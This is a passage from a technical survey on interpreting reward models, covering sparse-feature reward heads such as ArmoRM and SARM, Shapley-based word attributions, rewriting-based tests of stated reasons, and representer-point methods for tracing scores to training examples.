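An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted on a web forum without peer review, tried to check the names more systematically, first by testing whether the outputs are distinct. Across 1,600 responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, 25 of the 171 pairs of outputs had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. Yet the weight vectors wᵢ are close to perpendicular, and their overlap accounted for only 28 per cent of the variation in these correlations.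 The covariance of two outputs is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of φ, so outputs with perpendicular weight vectors can still be strongly correlated if responses vary mainly along a few directions.

The audit also trained linear classifiers to predict from φ whether an output was above its median, and they were right 74 to 92 per cent of the time. Every output is a linear function of φ by construction, so a linear classifier could hardly fail this test, whatever the output measures.

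The more informative test measured how often each output alone ranked the preferred response higher. Only one of the 19 outputs reached 65 per cent on 800 HH-RLHF pairs, but 17 did on RewardBench. A preferred response can be better in many ways at once, so these results are weak evidence about whether an output measures what its name describes. The audit therefore built pairs from HelpSteer2 in which one human rating differed by at least two points and the others by at most one. The verbosity output ordered 95 per cent of 200 verbosity pairs correctly, the complexity output 86 per cent of only 35 complexity pairs, and the helpfulness output 67 per cent of about 200 helpfulness pairs. On this evidence, "verbosity" describes its output well, while "helpfulness" is only a loose description. These outputs learned to predict the ratings in HelpSteer2's predecessor, however, so one should expect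 them to do well on HelpSteer2.

However, the audit mislabelled at least some of the 19 outputs. It reports results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which are on the official list. It probably has the names of the five HelpSteer ratings right, since a mislabelled output would be unlikely to order 95 per cent of the verbosity pairs correctly. Its results for safety and the other names are best ignored.

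### SARM: a linear head on sparse features

ArmoRM needs human or machine ratings for every quality it names. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by letting a sparse autoencoder find the qualities. In the first of two training stages, they run a Llama-3 language model on about a billion tokens of web text and collect the activation vector a at the last token of each sentence, halfway up the network. They chose sentence endings because they wanted features that describe a whole passage, and activations at other tokens mostly reflect the word at hand. The autoencoder is then trained to compress and rebuild these vectors:

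z = TopK(W_enc(a − b_pre)), â = W_dec z + b_pre.

TopK keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. The loss is the squared distance between a and â. There are 16 times as many features as a has entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

The second stage turns this into a reward model. Zhang and colleagues discard the upper half of the transformer and the autoencoder's decoder, and place a linear head directly on z at the last token of the response:

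r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ.

They train with the Bradley-Terry loss on the Skywork preference dataset.

Reading z directly has a real advantage over attaching an autoencoder to a finished reward model. In the second case, with dᵢ as the decoder's direction for feature i and φ̂ as the autoencoder's reconstruction of φ, the score would be

r = Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_pre + w·(φ − φ̂) + b.

The term w·(φ − φ̂) is the part of the score that the features miss. It is not guaranteed to be small, because the autoencoder was trained without w. SARM has no such term, because whatever its encoder misses cannot affect the score.

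In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder but train the lower half of the transformer together with the head. The encoder therefore receives activations that differ from those it was trained on, and no term in the loss preserves the features' original meanings. The names at least describe the finished model, because Zhang and colleagues assign them after training. One could check how far the activations have drifted by testing how well the original decoder still reconstructs them.

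On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM model (4.3 billion parameters) scored slightly higher than the best Skywork model in the comparison (7.5 billion parameters).

| Category | SARM-4B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | −1.2 |
| Precise instruction-following | 42.5 | 40.6 | +1.9 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 60.1 | +3.8 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | −2.9 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 | +1.9 |
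| Ties | 79.6 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 | +1.8 |

Most of the lead comes from Ties, a category of questions with several equally correct answers. Without it, the averages would be 72.4 and 71.7. The two SARM models built on a smaller Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2, below ArmoRM's 66.5. Sparse features evidently don't have to reduce accuracy much, but the table doesn't show that they improve it. Testing that would require a comparison with an ordinary linear head on the same half of the same transformer. The closest comparison in the paper is a model that replaces the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. That model scored 68.4. A model whose encoder was trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings scored 71.5.

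The names come from GPT-4o, which reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. Some of the published examples don't fit the names well. A feature named "ethical considerations", which has a positive weight, is active on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also on a stock closing line that invites further questions. A feature named "derogatory and offensive" is active on a joke about bar customers of different nationalities and on advice to live frugally under an alias. GPT-4o found no clear deviation from the theme for either feature. Since SARM reads only the last token, it would not be surprising if a feature responded partly to how an answer ends, and "polite ending" would be a less reassuring explanation of a high score than "ethical considerations".

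### Changing a weight and changing a text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could steer SARM's preferences through its features. They picked the feature whose activity best separated preferred from rejected responses on safety prompts, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored RewardBench 2 again. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts shifted upwards, while the pooled scores of all other responses barely changed. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable".

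We know before the experiment that multiplying wᵢ by k changes the score of a single response by exactly (k − 1)wᵢzᵢ. The experiment adds that the feature is active on good answers to safety prompts and seldom elsewhere, which is decent evidence that it deserves a name related to safety. The evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had plotted the rejected answers to the same safety prompts separately. They pool these with all the responses to other prompts, so a shift in the rejected answers would be hard to see.

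None of this involves a change to the text. If someone edits a response, the change in score is

Δr = Σᵢ wᵢΔzᵢ,

and the weight of one feature predicts Δr only if the edit leaves the other features alone. Few edits do. Adding a safety warning to an answer also makes it longer, changes its tone and may change how it ends.

TopK also makes the effect of an edit harder to predict, because removing one active feature lets another take its place. Suppose K is 2, and the encoder computes 3, 2 and 1.5 for three features with weights 1, 1 and −2. The first two are active, and the score is 5. If an edit brings the first feature to zero and leaves the encoder's other outputs unchanged, the third feature enters the top two and the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1. Subtracting the first feature's contribution of 3 would have given a score of 2. With 192 active features, a feature that enters this way will usually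 be weak and matter less than it does here, but an edit can replace many features at once.

### Three interventions outside the sum

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used sparse features to choose training data. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the models' activations. To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activity on preferred responses, h⁺, with that on rejected ones, h⁻:

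sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time. The 32 features then provide a score for each preference pair, which is high if the preferred response shows more of the safe features, and less of the unsafe ones, than the rejected response does.

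When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4 per cent of pairs and retrained, accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 92.3 to 94.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger. Removing a random 4 per cent gave 93.0 and 94.3. Reversing the labels of a small number of high-scoring pairs lowered safety accuracy by much more than removal had raised it, and by far more than random reversals did, but barely affected accuracy on chat.

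The gains from removing pairs are small enough that the experiments need repeated runs. For the smaller model with 8 per cent of the pairs removed, one table in the paper lists a safety accuracy of 93.4 and another lists 92.9. With features from an autoencoder trained only on general text, accuracy was 90.3 after removing 4 per cent of the pairs and 93.5 after removing 8 per cent. The label reversals are more convincing and support the features' names, because they show that the features pick out pairs from which the model learns about safety. But SAFER uses the autoencoder only to observe the reward model. The experiments change the data and retrain the whole network, so they cannot show that a feature's weight in a head predicts anything.

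The most direct evidence on weights comes from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an editing method that trains a sparse encoder and decoder on the feature differences Δφ of preference pairs. It reserves one coordinate z_a for each of several surface attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Each reserved coordinate is trained to track measured differences in its attribute, such as the difference in word count, and to move in the expected direction when a response is rewritten, for example to be longer or shorter. On new data, these supervised coordinates had an average correlation of 0.55 with the measured attributes, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching coordinates in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. After rewrites, they moved in the expected direction 99 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained without the rewrites.

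The score's response to the attribute is another matter. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of editing the reward head to make it less dependent on an attribute. One uses the decoder's own direction for the coordinate, v_a. Removing that direction from w sets the coordinate's weight in the score to zero, which is how one would switch off a feature in SARM. The other uses the direction C_a = Cov(φ, z_a), the average way in which feature vectors change as the attribute increases. The edited head is

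w_new = w − λ (w·C_a / C_a·C_a) C_a,

apart from a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. At λ = 1 the edited score has no covariance with z_a on the source data, because Cov(w·φ, z_a) = w·C_a.

Averaged over five reward models, the decoder directions improved accuracy by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks of surface bias. The covariance directions improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. A short calculation suggests why. If the decoder rebuilds φ well as a sum of zⱼvⱼ, then

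C_a ≈ Σⱼ Cov(zⱼ, z_a) vⱼ.

The covariance direction contains v_a and every other feature that tends to occur with the attribute. Most of the reward for length or confidence apparently comes through these other features, so someone who read the length coordinate's weight off the head would have badly underestimated how much the score depends on length.

The covariance direction doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Longer answers often contain more relevant detail, and the edit also penalises some of that detail. Liu and colleagues limit this effect by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs drops by no more than a fixed amount. The benchmarks also favour such edits. On one benchmark, built from human preferences that conflict with style, the unedited models were right only 33 per cent of the time on average, so almost any weakening of the stylistic preference would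 improve accuracy.

A stronger result is that the edits also affect language models trained on the edited score. Nadaf had left open whether edits of this kind would do so. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, once with its original head and once with a head edited for several attributes together. With the edited head, Llama-3.2-3B's answers averaged 291 words instead of 318, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality almost the same (4.02 and 4.01 out of 10). Qwen3-4B's answers also became shorter, and their rated quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53.

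An experiment in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) is a less direct test of attributions to sparse features than it first appears. It applies SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to a linear classifier rather than a reward model. The classifier predicts whether a film review is positive from 32,768 sparse features of GPT-2 Small, a frozen language model, and its form closely resembles that of SARM's head. For a linear classifier, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation.

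Xie and Al-Moubayed then steered 116 features one at a time. They added a little to each feature's activation at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The size of a feature's average SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of its steering effect, but the signed average did not predict the effect's direction (−0.054). The classifier's weights predicted direction better (0.410) but did not predict size (0.096).

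SHAP may still describe the classifier correctly despite these low correlations. Adding α to feature j changes the classifier's own output by exactly αwⱼ, but Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured a different output, GPT-2's next-word prediction, which depends on the layers above the features. They found that a feature can help a linear head predict a label even if the language model hardly uses that feature when generating text. SARM keeps none of the original Llama model's layers above its features, so this mismatch cannot arise between its features and its score. The mismatch does matter when someone interprets a SARM weight as a fact about the original Llama model.

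In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the text itself. They appended a clause with clear sentiment to neutral sentences, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and tested whether SHAP could identify the features whose activations had changed. Their measure was the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. SHAP scored 79 per cent for added clauses and 52 per cent for deleted words, compared with 61 and 50 per cent for the classifier's weights alone. The deletions did have an effect, shifting GPT-2's output in the expected direction 77 per cent of the time, but SHAP could not locate it in the features. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If reward models behave the same way, a list of active features will be a poor guide to the effect of deleting a phrase.

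### Training only the linear head

ArmoRM and SARM both end in a weighted sum, but the part that learns from preferences is not linear in either model. ArmoRM learns its gate, a nonlinear network, from preference pairs, and SARM's training updates half a transformer. The remaining option is to freeze the whole network that computes φ and train only w. Training is then logistic regression on the feature differences Δφ, and a small penalty on large weights gives the loss a single minimum. Two runs that reach this minimum produce the same reward model, unlike the repeated full training runs of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. Refitting the head is also the same as full retraining, so deleting a preference pair and refitting shows what that pair contributed. Fitting a linear head takes little compute. Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's 19 rating outputs on an ordinary CPU from saved feature vectors.

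ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench with a frozen transformer, but partly because of its gate. The informal audit gives a rough idea of how accurate the linear part is alone. The 17 outputs that passed the audit's threshold ranked 79 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly on average, whether or not their names are right. Each output had learned to predict a single rating, so a head trained directly on preferences should do better. BiasReducer's results also suggest that frozen features often contain information the head doesn't use. The version that combines several edits changes only w, and it raised average accuracy on the hard subset of RM-Bench from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent. The better of two methods that fine-tuned the reward model reached 56.8 per cent.

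However, all these transformers had already been trained on preferences. The network inside ArmoRM was a Bradley-Terry reward model before Wang and colleagues froze it. Refitting the head shows what a HelpSteer rating contributed to ArmoRM's ratings, but not what the earlier preference pairs contributed to φ. A complete account of the training data would require freezing a language model that had not been trained on preferences, and its features might be less useful to the head.

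A reward model with a frozen network is still unreadable, because its linear head takes thousands of unnamed numbers as input. A linear head on the frozen network's sparse features would have inputs that can be named. Xie and Al-Moubayed's sentiment classifier is a small example of this design, with an accuracy of 76 per cent. Liu and colleagues mention SparseRM, which models preferences with sparse representations, as related work. In a reward model of this kind, the score would be an exact sum of the features' contributions, and one could compute how each preference pair affects the weights. The feature names would need the same tests as SARM's, and only edits to actual responses could show whether the weights predict how the score changes.

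## Additive explanations over words, and tests by editing the response

A weighted sum of features doesn't show which words of a response raised or lowered its score, even if the features are well named. The usual way to score words is to fit a second, much simpler model to the reward model's behaviour. One hides some of the words, scores the rest with the reward model, repeats this for many choices of hidden words, and looks for word scores whose sums reproduce the results. This sum is linear in the words, but unlike the reward head, it is not part of the reward model. It can match the full response's score exactly and still give the wrong score for every version with words hidden.

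### Fitting a sum of word scores

For a response of n words, let mᵢ be 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. An additive surrogate is a formula

g(m) = s₀ + s₁m₁ + … + sₙmₙ,

where s₀ is the score with every word hidden and sᵢ is the score given to word i. The most common choice for sᵢ is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. To compute it, reveal the words one at a time in a random order, note how much the reward score changes when word i appears, and average that change over all possible orders. As a formula,

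sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [r(S with i) − r(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other words and r(S) is the reward score when only the words in S are visible. In every order the changes add up to the full score minus the score with nothing visible, so the Shapley values do too.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, illustrate this with the response "I like apples". In their invented figures, the words alone score 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. "I like" scores 0.9, "I" with "apples" scores 1.3, "like apples" scores 1.7, and the full sentence scores 2.1. The Shapley values, 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, add up to 2.1 and also predict the scores of the partial sentences fairly well. The largest error is for "I" with "apples", where the sum is 1.48 and the true score is 1.3.

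Calculating Shapley values exactly for n units takes 2ⁿ scores, which is impossible for a long response. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces n by treating phrases or whole sentences as the units. Both papers also use Owen values, which put the units into nested groups and, when valuing one unit, add or remove the other groups only as whole blocks, so the number of scores grows with n². Owen values are in general only an approximation of Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues describe them as equal. For example, if three words earn a point only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of one third, but grouping the first two words gives Owen values of a quarter, a quarter and a half.

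### The interaction that a sum cannot carry

Suppose a response contains the words "not" and "helpful", and the reward model scores the four possible versions as follows.

| Visible words | True score | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "helpful" | 2 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −2 |
| both | −2 | −2 |

"Helpful" raises the score by 2 when it is added first and lowers it by 2 when it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is 0. "Not" changes nothing when it is added first and lowers the score by 4 when it is added second, so its value is −2. The values add up to the score of the full text, but they predict a score of 0 for "helpful" alone, when the true score is 2. They also predict that deleting "not" would raise the score by 2, when the true increase is 4.

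If h and k equal 1 when "helpful" and "not" are visible and 0 otherwise, the true score is 2h − 4hk. The product hk is an interaction, an effect that depends on both words being present, and a sum of separate word scores cannot represent it. The Shapley value splits the −4 equally between the two words. Scores of 2 for "helpful" and 0 for "not" are correct for each word alone, but they give 2 for the pair, whose true score is −2. Any additive formula is wrong by at least 1 on at least one of the four texts.

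The linear reward head doesn't help, because the interaction is already present in φ:

w·[φ(both) − φ("helpful") − φ("not") + φ(neither)] = −4.

### Word scores as training rewards

Koo et al. and Cao et al. compute word scores to train language models. Ordinary RLHF gives the reward only after the last token, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier choices contributed to it. Cao et al. instead give each unit's Shapley value as a reward when the language model finishes writing that unit.

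Both papers prove that splitting the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged. The proofs are not evidence that the word scores are right, because splitting the reward equally among all tokens would also leave the best policy unchanged.

Cao and colleagues also trained with equal shares of the reward as a comparison. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward after training was 1.60 with a single final reward, 1.68 with equal shares and 4.35 with Shapley values. On helpful dialogue, the averages were 6.93, 6.17 and 7.31 respectively. A language-model judge preferred the Shapley-trained summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 61.2 per cent of the time. The placement of the reward evidently matters, so the Shapley values contain useful information about which parts of a text contribute to its score. But a training signal can be useful without accurately predicting how the score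 would change if someone deleted a phrase.

Koo and colleagues use a softmax to turn their word scores into positive shares that add up to 1, then multiply each share by the response's score. When that score is negative, most of the penalty can fall on the wrong word. For example, if "not helpful" scores −2 and its word scores are −2 for "not" and 0 for "helpful", the shares are 0.12 and 0.88, so "not" gets −0.24 and "helpful" gets −1.76. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) also uses non-negative shares, for sentences, so a good sentence in a response with a negative score still gets a negative reward. Cao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sign of each value.

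The effect on Koo and colleagues' results is hard to judge. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the trained model's answers over those from before reinforcement learning. Replacing a single final reward with Shapley-based rewards raised this rate from 48.7 to 54.0 per cent on helpful dialogue, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.8 per cent on another dataset, UltraFeedback. A tuned mixture of Shapley-based scores and scores from LIME, which fits a linear formula to randomly masked texts, raised the rates to 56.3 per cent on helpful dialogue and 64.8 per cent on UltraFeedback.

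### Texts with holes in them

Even without interactions, the word scores depend on how the reward model scores incomplete text. Koo and colleagues describe replacing hidden words with a mask marker, and Cao and colleagues replace them with empty spaces. Madsen and colleagues object to replacements that a model never saw in training, and this objection can be raised against both methods. Other papers study this problem, including *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021).

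Cao and colleagues accept the objection. They write that r(S) would ideally be the expected score when the language model fills in the gaps, and they use empty spaces as a practical approximation. They also list as a limitation their assumption that a reward model can score partial text. Filling in the gaps would produce realistic texts, but it would require several samples for every S and would not remove the interaction between "not" and "helpful".

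Koo and colleagues treat the word scores as noisy and search for the mixture of scoring methods that gives the highest reward on validation prompts. The search can give less weight to a method that works badly in training, but it can't correct an error caused by masking, because every method relies on masked text and shares that error.

The units' values also depend on the arbitrary level of the reward scores, because Cao and colleagues set the value of an empty response to 0 instead of measuring it. Preference training allows a reward model to score every response to a prompt c points higher, and each of the n units would then gain c/n points. With five sentences and c = 5, a sentence's value could rise from −0.5 to +0.5 although no comparison between responses has changed. Measuring the empty response's score, s₀, would remove this problem because the shift would cancel.

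### Rewriting a response along named attributes

One can now test an explanation without masking words, by having a language model rewrite the response into another complete response. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pair of responses, one of which the reward model prefers. GPT-4o identifies words relevant to each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. It then rewrites the preferred response to be worse on one attribute, or the rejected response to be better. A rewrite that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. Together they show which changes would have reversed the preference.

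Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, on 150 pairs from each of three datasets. Their attribute rewrites produced counterfactuals for both responses in 69 per cent of pairs about harmlessness, 80 per cent of pairs about helpfulness and 33 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Random rewrites by GPT-4o did so in 22, 21 and 4 per cent. Much of the difference arises because only the attribute rewrites are designed to reverse the preference.

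In a larger sample, they counted how often each attribute's rewrite reversed the preference. Only one of the three models had been trained on the harmlessness data. When rewrites made preferred responses from that dataset worse, this model was most sensitive to harmlessness, evasiveness, privacy and neutrality, as one would hope. However, the reversal rate is a crude measure, and less informative than the change in score, because it depends on the original margin. A rewrite that lowers the score by one point reverses a preference with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3, even if the model treats the attribute identically in both.

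Single examples can also mislead. Inserting "the hell" into one polite refusal raised its scores from two reward models, including one with 8 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues made the same insertion in 110 evasive answers. The larger of those two models scored the rude version higher only 30 per cent of the time, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 did so only 15 per cent of the time. The three small models scored it higher 51 to 75 per cent of the time. This is their cleanest test, because the edit is nearly the same each time and changes little else.

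Most of the rewrites are much less controlled. GPT-4o receives both responses and their scores, with instructions to change the named attribute and also to make the rewritten response better or worse overall than the other one. A reversal may therefore have little to do with the attribute. Jiang and colleagues limit the changes by telling GPT-4o to centre them on the words it identified. On the harmlessness data, this reduced the average distance in meaning between the rewrite and the original from 0.48 to 0.36. Allowing changes only at those words reduced it further, to 0.30, but the share of pairs with counterfactuals for both responses fell from 68 to 49 per cent.

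### Correcting for what else the rewrite changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how badly an unintended change can distort the result. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews to change whether they started with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

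Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text a second time, to restore its original attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of that review started with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect was zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the single-rewrite estimate became steadily less accurate.

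Their proof that the correction works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the unintended changes and a part that depends on everything else. The second assumption is additivity again, and it fails if typos lower the reward more in a confident answer than in a hesitant one. The double rewrite then measures the effect of confidence in text that GPT-4o has already cleaned up, which may differ from its effect in the original. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and don't claim they always hold. They also acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective. The method estimates an average over many responses, so it doesn't explain why one particular response lost.

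### Testing a stated reason in both directions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain the scores of a pair of responses in its own words, without a fixed list of attributes. A typical reason is "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". To test each reason, a rewriting model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and separately removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score.

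The explainer first learns from 4,825 examples with reasons written by GPT-4o, then generates several reasons for each of 4,000 further pairs. Reasons that pass both tests become preferred outputs, and an equal number that fail at least one become rejected outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the explainer to make the preferred outputs more likely. He and colleagues evaluated three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the percentage of reasons that passed both tests, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

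| Source of the reasons | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Explainer before DPO | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Explainer after DPO | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

Training on the test outcomes clearly helps, and three training runs for RM-Mistral-7B gave similar results. The absolute success rates are harder to interpret. Any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small, so edits that moved the scores at random would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues give no success rate for random edits. Many of their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of reasons, so reasons that the rewriting model could not apply probably count as failures. That would put broad attributes such as clarity at a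 disadvantage.

One of their examples shows that passing the tests can be little evidence of an effect's size. The question was how many legs a MacBook has. The response explaining that it has none scored 3.61, and the one answering "four" scored −3.13. All three reasons passed both tests.

| Reason | Change when added | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.46 | −2.29 |
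| Clarifies the context or analogy | +5.56 | −0.33 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.73 | −0.69 |

If the three effects were additive, adding a behaviour to one response would change the score by as much as removing it from the other. But the additions raise the score by 12.76 points in total and the removals lower it by 3.31, while the gap between the original responses is 6.73. The behaviours probably overlap, since a sentence about the shape of a laptop also makes clear that it has no legs. Making two of the edits separately and then together would measure the overlap, as with the four versions of "not helpful", but all three papers on rewriting change only one thing at a time.

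He and colleagues also try to keep the rewrites narrow. A language model first checks that the behaviour is present in one response and absent from the other, then picks out short phrases to edit. On 50 pairs, GPT-5-mini rated the edits 9.60 out of 10 for additions and 9.32 for removals, compared with 9.38 and 7.97 for rewrites without this guidance. GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits, but a second judge gave similar ratings.

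Testing in both directions gives some further protection against false reasons. A rewriter that always fixes typos raises the score in both tests. This makes a false reason more likely to pass the addition test but also more likely to fail the removal test. The protection fails if rewriting tends to improve bad responses and damage good ones, because a false reason could then pass both tests. Running both tests with reasons taken from unrelated pairs could check for this.

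The reasons have also helped repair reward models. He and colleagues collected those that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human judges, and grouped them into biases such as padding and overly formal language. They planted these flaws in rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting pairs, mixed with ordinary preference pairs. On the benchmark of planted flaws from *HARVE*, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 77.8 per cent for FsfairX-LLaMA3, from 70.2 to 78.7 for RM-Mistral-7B and from 76.9 to 78.0 for the Skywork model. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary pairs alone gave 74.8, 76.2 and 77.6 per cent, so the reasons account for 0.4 to 3.1 points of the improvement.

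## Splitting a prediction over training examples through the last layer

Rewriting a response shows which of its properties raise or lower the score, but not which training examples gave the reward model those preferences. Because the last layer is linear, we can split a score over examples. The representer point method uses the fact that if the weights w are a sum over training examples, then so is every score. SimplEx instead writes the feature vector of a new response as a mixture of the feature vectors of known ones. Researchers developed both methods for classifiers. Each gives a sum that is exact or has a measurable error, but neither predicts what the score would have been without a particular example. For representer points, this is true even when the features stay fixed.

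### The representer theorem

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a classifier whose last layer multiplies a feature vector f by a matrix of weights Θ, with one row for each class. Training minimises the average loss over n examples plus a penalty λ|Θ|², with λ > 0, on the size of the last layer's weights (an L2 penalty). The theorem applies at any stationary point, where the gradient of this total is zero. The output for a test input t, before the softmax turns it into probabilities, is then

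Θf_t = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ·f_t), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂(Θfᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on training example i.

The proof starts at a stationary point, where the average gradient of the loss with respect to Θ plus 2λΘ equals zero. Because the layer is linear, each example's gradient is a multiple of its own feature vector fᵢ, so Θ is a weighted sum of the fᵢ. Multiplying that sum by f_t gives the theorem. The proof assumes nothing about the network below the last layer, so its depth makes no difference.

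A training example contributes a lot to the output for a class only if its weight αᵢ for that class and its similarity fᵢ·f_t are both large. Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that the theorem splits the output, whereas many related methods explain the loss. Splitting the output suits reward models because a new response has a score but no label to compute a loss from.

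The theorem needs both conditions. Without the penalty, the examples' gradients sum to zero at a stationary point, and Θ drops out of the equation. Later work, including *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023), extends the theorem to other penalties. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends.

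The formula can fail badly when its conditions don't hold. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a random subset of the training data, using networks whose last layers had been trained in the ordinary way. The paper measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was about −7 for a network that classifies handwritten digits and about −66 million for one that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. The cancer network had λ = 0.00001, so the formula multiplied its average error term, and any departure from the conditions, by 1/(2λ) = 50,000.

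### Refitting the last layer

Anyone who trains the classifier can meet the conditions by adding the penalty and optimising the last layer to high precision. For a finished model, Yeh and colleagues freeze everything below the last layer and fit a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. A small λ keeps the copy close to the original but makes the fit slower. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the sum over training examples had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual output probabilities. The refit took about 7 seconds, and splitting a prediction over all the training images then took a tenth of a second. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a training example more or less weight, took over four minutes.

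Fitting the copy to the original's outputs changes what the weights mean. If pᵢ is the original model's vector of probabilities for example i and qᵢ is the copy's, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss gives

αᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ) / (2λn).

The formula no longer contains the label of example i. The weight now measures how far the penalty has pulled the copy away from the original on that example. If we ran the same refit on photographs the original model had never seen, the contributions would still add up exactly to the copy's output, even though those photographs could not have influenced the original.

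### What the tests on mislabelled data measured

In their main quantitative test, Yeh and colleagues used a simple logistic regression to tell cars from horses in CIFAR-10. They flipped 40 per cent of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 55 per cent. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of the size of αᵢ, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the classifier. The user found as many wrong labels this way as with influence functions, and the corrected data gave higher test accuracy. Both methods did better than checking in a random order.

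The classifier in this test learned from the recorded labels, so the size of αᵢ is proportional to one minus the probability that the classifier gives to example i's recorded label. Checking the largest weights first therefore means checking the examples that the classifier fits worst. The ranking does not use the similarity fᵢ·f_t, which is supposed to connect a training example to a particular prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) makes the related criticism that such experiments test an example's influence on itself, although people usually want to know its influence on something else.

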